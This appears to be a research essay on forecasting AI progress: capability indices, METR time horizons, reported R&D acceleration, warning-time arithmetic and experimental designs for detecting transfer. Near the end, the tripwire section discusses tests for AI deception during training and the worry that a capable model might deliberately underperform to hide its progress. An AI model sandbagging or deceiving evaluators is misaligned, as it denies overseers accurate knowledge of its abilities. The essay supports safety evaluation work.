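The index can still show a change of pace, because the fit uses no information about dates or compute. If scores plotted against time form a straight line, the line comes from the benchmark results and the assumed S-curve, and the method does not force later scores to follow it. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on an earlier version of the scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

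A simple test for acceleration is to fit one straight line to the models that set records, then fit two lines that meet at some date. If the two lines fit better by more than chance would explain, the pace probably changed around that date. Ho and colleagues' interval, roughly 20% either way, suggests that this test could miss a small change but should eventually catch a doubling.

However, a doubling of the rate takes time to detect. If the rate went from 14 points a year to 28, the best model would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months and 7 points after six. One unusually good release could produce the 3.5-point gap, so analysts would need several more releases to be confident that the rate had doubled.

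Researchers have reported two accelerations. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the length of task that models can complete was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. The article predicts that growth will slow again once RL takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets, because developers will no longer be able to expand it so quickly. The index also began rising faster in 2024, but the two measures may share flaws, so their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration than it appears.

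The second acceleration is inside one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's broader estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. Epoch describes the public record over much of the same period with a single rate. The two findings are compatible, since a company can speed up by catching up with its competitors without moving the overall record much.

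Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) what a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing for experiments is unchanged, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

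This is the feedback loop that Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about. A doubling of overall progress that takes about a year to appear looks more like the visible steps Christiano forecast than a change within a month. But Cotra points out that the next steps could come quickly. A straightforward extrapolation, in which each improvement speeds up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation is based on one measured doubling, and using the lower end of METR's range would make the predicted progress much slower.

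### What METR's tasks can measure

METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. By early 2026 the best models were succeeding at most of the tasks, and the estimates became imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, was about 5 hours. The central estimates suggest that those two and a half months brought as much progress as eight or nine months at the old rate, but the interval allows for anything from almost no improvement to a thirteenfold one. METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable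 with the tasks it had.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

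The same proportional increase in time horizon may also reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly each time the time a human needs doubles. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon of a model that improved at a constant rate would therefore appear to jump between 2 and 30 minutes, much as strict scoring makes smooth progress look sudden.

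METR tried to extend these measurements to AI research in its update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Exponential growth continued on tasks that a program can check, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they fell short of people.

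Another of these tasks was to design a new test for AI models, which METR's staff then judged. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America also reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, which is hard to reconcile with that rating unless the borderline designs needed more work. These ratings are too coarse to show whether the improvement was smooth. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

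The best forecasts cover the skills that are easiest to check, which are also the skills that RL improves most readily. If research judgement started to improve faster, the existing trend lines would show little sign of it.

### Ability that remains uneven

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with the time horizons predicted from the same models' index scores. At a success rate of 80%, the predicted horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's horizon on internal work had also grown far more slowly since June than the extrapolations implied.

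Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, which could matter a great deal at an 80% threshold. If a fifth of tasks of every length were impossible, a perfect model would only just reach 80%, and any ordinary weakness would push its horizon close to zero. The comparison is better evidence that benchmark scores overstate usefulness than of exactly how much they overstate it.

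A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, performance on real work would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months, or later if it is improving more slowly. Broad competence would then arrive in stages, beginning with well-specified software tasks. METR similarly found that other domains follow their own exponential trends from different starting points, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

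Fable 5.2 shows the same unevenness within one release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, relays the business professor Ethan Mollick's description of it as "jagged AGI", a model with near-general ability and conspicuous gaps. It scored much higher than Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, but improved very little on some other benchmarks. It scored slightly lower on two tests in which a judge assesses finished work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest index scores.

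Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 improved at controlling robots, even on tasks it had never explicitly trained on. On RoboDojo, a benchmark that uses simulated two-armed robots, it did better than most systems built for robots. The announcement also lists improvements in coding, reasoning, vision and electronic design. These gains could come from transfer or from separate work in each area, and the announcement includes no baseline that would distinguish the two.

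### Why forecasters missed a steady trend

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

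Todd was more optimistic than most but had still predicted only 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. Because the relationship between ability and scores is S-shaped, a moderate error about the pace of progress can turn into a large error about the score, even without a jump in ability. Suppose the best model scores 12% on a benchmark, and a forecaster expects ability to rise by 10 points on the index over the next year. With a slope of 0.2 in the index's formula, the forecast would be 50%. If ability rises by 14 points instead, the score will be 69%, and if it rises by 20 points, 88%.

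Forecasters can also extrapolate from the wrong period. In January 2026, Cotra used the average doubling time since 2019 to forecast a time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She then raised the forecast to 24 hours to allow for a possible recent speed-up, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. By March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and the forecast looked much too low. Someone who waited for clear evidence of the faster trend before using it would have made an even lower forecast.

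These misses show that people can fail to foresee even gradual progress. A forecaster can be wrong about a steady trend by expecting it to be slower, so the misses don't show that progress was abrupt.

### Calculating warning time

Warning time can be estimated from the size of the gap and the speed at which models are closing it:

warning time = (level that matters − level at the first sign) / rate of progress − delay in testing − delay in disclosure

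Suppose a dangerous ability becomes serious at 190 on the index, and testers first detect it in a model at 176. At 14 points a year, the gap would close in 12 months. METR says a time horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Disclosure can take longer. METR (2026) dates its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23 but published them on November 9, 47 days later. Together these delays take up about two months, leaving about ten months of public warning.

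If progress is twice as fast, the gap closes in six months and the public gets four months of warning. The delays stay the same length when progress speeds up, so they take up a larger share of the time. With a gap of only five points, the public would get about ten weeks of warning at the slower rate and a few days at the faster one.

The rate may also change before the gap closes. If it starts at 14 points a year and doubles every six months, models will cover the 14 points in about seven and a half months instead of twelve. When progress is accelerating, a forecast that uses last year's rate therefore overestimates the time left, which is the more dangerous error.

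Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how long the response takes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). To leave that much time after a two-month delay, testers would have to detect an ability while it is still below the level that matters, and the table shows how far below.

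| Time needed to respond | Gap needed at 14 points a year | Gap needed at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5 points | 9 points |
| 90 days | 6 points | 12 points |
| 18 months | 23 points | 47 points |

For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart. A legislature that waited for the first sign of an ability would need that sign to appear in a model more than 20 points below the dangerous level, or about twice as far below if progress doubled in speed. It is therefore hard to justify waiting for a specific warning before starting on laws that take 18 months to work. Amodei's proposal is different because the wait would itself slow progress, giving evaluators some of the time they need if competitors waited too.

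The calculation works best for abilities that improve along with the general trend. It can fail badly for an ability with a real threshold, because there may be no first sign. It is also unreliable for research judgement and other skills whose rate of improvement nobody can yet measure.

### Models the public has not seen

Public benchmarks measure released models, but the pace of research inside a company depends on the best model its staff can use. If an internal model scores five points above the public record, outsiders who count from that record will overestimate their warning time by 4.3 months at the usual rate of improvement. A company can widen this gap by merging its specialist models shortly before a release.

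Outside evaluators only partly close the gap between what developers know and what the public knows. METR's policy is to publish a model's time horizon only once the model is public and the estimate is sound, so its chart cannot warn people about an unreleased model. METR does test some models before release, including Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but without some of the safeguards against misuse. Weeks before Fable 5.2 set the public record, METR had judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor on checkable tasks. Anthropic and METR had that warning in September, but it did not reach the public until November.

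Published assessments can also leave out evidence. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, it was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but because of the redactions, outsiders who want to know whether progress will double again have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR reports considerable uncertainty about how to interpret what it saw.

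## How tests should be designed to detect transfer

Scores in many domains can rise together without any transfer, so a test for transfer has to change what a model trains on, or at least give every model the same preparation.

### Why a table of scores is not enough

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 open models on MMLU's exam questions and GSM8K's school maths problems. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones and 19 points higher on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, both differences shrank to about half a point. The newer models had been ahead mostly because they had more practice at that type of task. Memorised answers probably weren't the cause, because on two other benchmarks the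 newer models were ahead only after the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice.

Direct practice can account for almost all of a score. In *MixtureVitae* (2025), a model trained on a full mixture of data solved 47% of GSM8K problems. Otherwise similar models solved 41% when trained without the web text and 3% when trained without the instruction and reasoning data. A reader who saw only the 47% in a results table could not tell which data produced it.

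Giving every model the same practice before testing removes much of this confusion. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this for 61 models on 24 benchmarks, which required 1,464 fine-tuned models. The average agreement between benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, a leaderboard with this rule would rank models by their underlying quality even if developers trained strategically. But equal practice doesn't measure transfer, since a larger model may learn any task faster whether or not its training domains helped each other.

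### Comparing joint and single-domain models

The most direct design compares a joint model with single-task baselines, as the scaling experiments did. With six domains and equal compute for each model, this takes seven full-length runs. Matching the amount of data in each domain instead takes far less compute, because the six single-domain runs together use only as much as the joint run. The comparison can fail if a single-domain model has to repeat scarce data many times, or if the training settings suit either the joint or the single-domain models better. It also covers only the domains chosen for training.

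Repeating the comparison at several model sizes shows whether transfer is growing. The *ATLAS* transfer score can be used for this, since it compares how many tokens two models need to reach the same loss. Scoring every pair of six domains would take 15 two-domain models and six single-domain models, or 63 training runs at three sizes. But these pairwise scores might not predict what happens when all six domains are mixed.

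### Leaving one domain out

In a leave-one-domain-out test, researchers train a model on every domain except one and then test it on the one they left out. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes an early version, in which researchers sorted the 22 sources of a large text collection into nine domains and removed each in turn. They warned that the divisions were subjective and could not separate the text perfectly.

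A model can learn a great deal about a subject from the fragments that filtering leaves behind. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from the training text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to keep biology. When they removed whole documents, a model trained on unfiltered text needed about 30 times less compute to match the largest filtered model's loss on medical text. When they removed individual medical tokens, it needed more than 7,000 times less. Much of what looked like transfer after document filtering must therefore have come from medical passages in the remaining documents.

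In both versions, the disadvantage of the filtered models grew with size. Unfamiliar vocabulary probably explains part of the loss, but the largest models with token filtering also scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. For this domain and range of sizes, transfer from biology and other text was a poor substitute for training on medical text.

*RedOne* (2025) reports a more favourable trend in models for social networks. On three tasks for which the models had no direct training data, it compared models trained on general and social network data with models trained on social network data alone. The general data helped, more visibly in larger models. The two results are compatible, because general data can become more useful as models grow while direct training becomes even more useful.

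Leaving a domain out of RL takes less compute, since the starting model already exists. In *SCOPE*, Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on long question answering, summarising, planning and writing, then repeated the training four times, leaving out one domain each time.

| Test | Before RL | All four domains | Without the matching domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53.9 | 57.7 | 54.8 |
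| Creative writing | 24.9 | 28.4 | 20.3 |

The other domains contributed at most about a quarter of the gain in planning, and they made creative writing worse. Health advice test scores were also higher in all four reduced runs than in the full run, which suggests some interference.

Kwan and colleagues emphasise a different figure, the full run's average lead over the best reduced run on eight tests. This lead grew from 0.24 to 0.99 to 1.55 points during training, which they interpret as compounding transfer. But some of these tests resemble the omitted domain, which the full run practised directly, and that practice alone could explain the growing lead.

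### A design with 21 runs

Suppose a developer has training text from six domains: coding, maths, medicine, law, fiction and news. At each of three model sizes, the developer trains one model on all six domains and six models that each leave out a different domain, for a total of 21 runs. Every run at a given size uses the same number of tokens, with extra text from the other five domains replacing any missing one.

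The models have 100 million, 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters and train on 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so each size costs 16 times as much as the one below it. The whole design costs

7 × (1 + 1/16 + 1/256) ≈ 7.5

times as much as one of the largest runs, or about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations. That is less than one part in 40,000 of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Developers already do similar work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes small trial runs in which half the data came from an established mixture and half from a new source under test.

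The developer measures loss on fresh text from the omitted domain. These invented results show two possible patterns:

| Loss | 100 million | 400 million | 1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, all six domains | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Coding, trained without coding | 2.60 | 2.15 | 1.80 |
| **Gap** | **0.60** | **0.35** | **0.15** |
| Medicine, all six domains | 2.40 | 2.15 | 1.95 |
| Medicine, trained without medicine | 2.90 | 2.75 | 2.65 |
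| **Gap** | **0.50** | **0.60** | **0.70** |

In both cases, the loss on the omitted domain falls as models get larger. This alone is only a first hint of growing transfer, since larger models also get better at grammar and other features that all text shares. In coding, the loss falls faster than it does for models trained on all six domains, so training on the other five replaces more and more of the direct training. The largest model that never trained on coding matches a model a quarter of its size that trained on all six domains. In medicine, the gap between models trained with and without the domain widens, much as Rathi and Radford found.

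If coding alone behaved this way, the developer would have found a link between coding and some other domain, perhaps maths. If the gaps in all six domains narrowed sharply between the same two sizes, that would be evidence of a shared skill that helps only past a threshold. The argument for sudden generality depends on such a skill.

Chance alone can produce what looks like either pattern. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that ten copies of the same small model, trained from different random starting points, learned a simple repetition task at different times, and some never learned it. But small runs take little compute to repeat. Training nine more copies of all 14 smaller runs would add only about 4.2 times the compute of one of the largest runs.

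*SuperValid* (2026) finds that loss on varied material from a whole domain predicts ability better than loss on a single benchmark. The replacement text also gives each remaining domain 20% more data, so a domain that does better in a reduced run may be benefiting from the extra data rather than from reduced interference. A further run with one-sixth less data overall would help to separate the two effects.

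Three model sizes also can't show whether a gap closes steadily or at a threshold. The developer could forecast the coding gap at 6.4 billion parameters and then train two models of that size to check. Those two runs would take about 32 times as much compute as one run at the previous largest size, and over four times as much as the original design.

### Unseen tasks and what memorising could achieve

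Researchers can also test a finished model on tasks it has not seen, without changing the training data. They then need to know how well the model could do by treating each new task as one it has already practised, as the specialised solver does in the regression experiments. Only performance above this baseline is evidence of generalising. For language tasks, nobody can calculate the baseline exactly, but a researcher could approximate it by applying the most similar training task's solution to the new task.

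Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026), in *LatentGym*, built environments that show whether a model uses what it learned in earlier rounds. In one, a model has to guess a number from 1 to 1,000 in each of ten rounds, and the answer is always one of the same two numbers. A model that repeats a standard halving strategy needs about nine guesses every round, while one that notices the pattern can soon succeed in one or two. RL on sequences of games like this improved play even in environments left out of training. Since all seven environments were text games, this is transfer between similar tasks.

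Testing a model only on new questions is a weak test of transfer. Chen and colleagues used RL to train one model on a maths benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions. Both scored 74.0% on the test. When models learned by imitating written solutions instead, the one trained on the training questions scored 42.0% and the one trained on the test questions scored 64.2%. The researchers conclude that unseen questions no longer show whether RL generalises. RL may memorise little, because the reward indicates only whether an answer is right. Either way, success on questions from the same source is weak evidence of transfer to distant domains.

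Testing on material newer than the model doesn't fully solve the problem either. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested forecasting models on data published after their release. On weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, the best pretrained model had 28% less error than the best classical method, but most of its model family's training data was of this kind. A classical method ranked first on electricity data, and no method stood out on exchange rates. The models could not have memorised the answers, but they had already learned how Wikipedia traffic behaves.

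A test can also be too distant from training. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, recommends specifying in advance what knowledge should carry over. If the training tasks demonstrate the whole test procedure, a model can reuse a template. If the training tasks have nothing in common with the test, failure shows only that there was nothing to transfer. The benchmark spreads simple rules across five training tasks and recombines them in five test tasks.

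### Light fine-tuning as an early sign

A model that fails a task may still be close to learning it. Testers can check by fine-tuning it on a small number of examples and measuring how quickly it improves. Suppose three successive models need 10,000, 2,000 and 400 examples to reach 50%. All three might score zero without fine-tuning, so an ordinary test would show no change. If the trend continues, the next two models will need 80 and then 16 examples, few enough to fit in a prompt.

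Snell and colleagues based their forecasts of sudden abilities on this idea. They fine-tuned saved copies from the training of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E is the pretraining loss at which a model starts to beat chance. The other letters are fitted constants. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should start to beat chance without fine-tuning. The predictions held for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that the researchers had left out of the fit.

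The method gave a fourfold lead in compute only on MMLU and GSM8K. On tests of common sense and grammar the lead was about twofold, which cuts the earlier estimate of a year's notice to about six months. Snell and colleagues contrast these leads with forecasts across a thousandfold range of compute for tasks that models can already partly do. They also predicted that the Llama 2 family would begin to solve a set of hard coding problems at about 325 billion parameters, but no model existed to test the prediction.

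*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* applies the method to real software repairs with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 5% to as much as 44%, and the fitted curves explained at least 95% of the variation. A close fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about larger models.

Fine-tuning tests take fairly little compute but have two weaknesses. The tester needs good examples of the task, which may not exist for research judgement and would be dangerous to collect for weapons design. Fine-tuning can also teach an ability outright, so quick learning doesn't prove that the model already had most of it. Fine-tuning an older model and a model trained without related domains on the same examples would help show how much of the ability came from transfer.

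### Testing again after a merge

To test whether a jump in scores after a merge involves transfer, the developer should record each specialist's scores before the merge and compare the merged model with the best specialist in each domain. If there is transfer, the merged model would score higher than the specialists, but the test also needs a joint or longer-trained baseline to rule out the effect of extra training.

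Testers should also give the merged model tasks that combine domains, such as writing software that applies a tax law. Six domains form 15 pairs, so 20 tasks per pair would make 300. These tests require no new pretraining, but someone has to write the tasks. Testers should repeat the combined tasks after light fine-tuning, in case the model lacks only a little practice.

### Tripwires and the continuity assumption

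Frequent tests are most useful if dangerous abilities have weaker forerunners. In *Continuity Assumptions*, Jan Kulveit argues that continuous progress, even if steep, produces systems of intermediate ability. Kulveit's example is a set of tripwires, tasks that test for deception throughout training. If ability is continuous, a model will not go from being very bad at deception to dangerously good at it in one training step, so developers would first see a model that deceives clumsily. They could then slow or stop training, try out remedies on that model, and use it to convince others of the danger.

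Tripwires can also cover behaviour too rare to appear in a short test. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method that takes the queries in a small sample that are most likely to draw out a harmful response, and uses them to estimate how much worse the worst query would be in a far larger set.

One commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* objected that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI also expect some curves to look continuous in hindsight, but doubt that anyone can identify the important curves beforehand. A developer might watch deception scores rise gradually while the decisive change occurred in an untested skill. Kulveit replied that the disagreement is about jumps in the dimensions that matter, which leaves open how to identify those dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, still lists forecasting a threshold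 from small models and internal measurements as an open problem.

Leave-one-domain-out runs partly address this objection because they can show that a shared skill is improving before anyone has identified it. But they work only if at least one of the chosen domains depends on that skill and the skill appears in models small enough to test.

Another commenter imagined an AI that went from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours, and saw no practical difference between that and a jump. Kulveit answered that developers control training and could stop at roughly human level. That would require automatic checks during the run and someone with the authority to act on them. A third objection was that a capable model might deliberately underperform so that its progress appeared to level off. Fine-tuning it to succeed at the task is a partial check, since a model that learns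 suspiciously fast may already have had the ability.

### Contamination, saturation and access

Any of these tests can fail if answers leak into the training data. Removing exact copies is not enough. *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that searches for exact copies miss paraphrased questions and training sets derived from a benchmark. A developer can also look for looser matches. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, or about five million pairs, checking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This kind of check requires access to the training data.

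Outsiders can fine-tune open models or run their own experiments on models whose training data are public, but they usually can't tell which domains a leading commercial model was trained on. To test such a model, an outside evaluator could choose the domains for a leave-one-out experiment and have the developer run it under supervision. The developer would need to disclose the losses and the filtering method, but not the training text.

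Tests can also use obscure tasks. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that leading models of July 2026 played a little-known card-based game up to 30 times without improving, even though they could take notes. An expert achieved about 20 of the game's 21 objectives and the models scored far lower, so there is room to detect progress by newer models. The game will lose this value if developers start to train on similar games, and outsiders may not know when that happens.

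Most older benchmarks are too easy to show much gain from transfer, because a model that already scores 98% has almost no room to improve. Reporting results by difficulty can help. Chen and colleagues trained five models on maths problems of different difficulty and found that their average scores were nearly identical, although their scores on the hardest problems differed greatly. METR has had trouble with long tasks and with judging open-ended work, which suggests that harder tests will also take longer to build and score.

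### How often to test

If testers run a test every few months, a sign that appears just after one test will go unseen until the next. The longest safe interval is therefore

interval = warning time − time needed to respond

In the earlier example, a gap of 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index gave ten months of warning, or four if progress doubled in speed. If the response takes three months, testers would have to run the test at least every seven months in the first case and every month in the second. With a gap of 10 points at the faster rate, no testing schedule would leave enough time to respond, so people would need an earlier sign or a quicker response.

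Developers should therefore schedule tests by progress as well as by date. They can run automatic tripwires on saved copies throughout training, and fine-tuning tests on each new base model before staff start using it for research. They need to repeat the 21-run design mainly when the training data or method changes substantially, because a new data mixture can change which domains help each other even if the model stays the same size.
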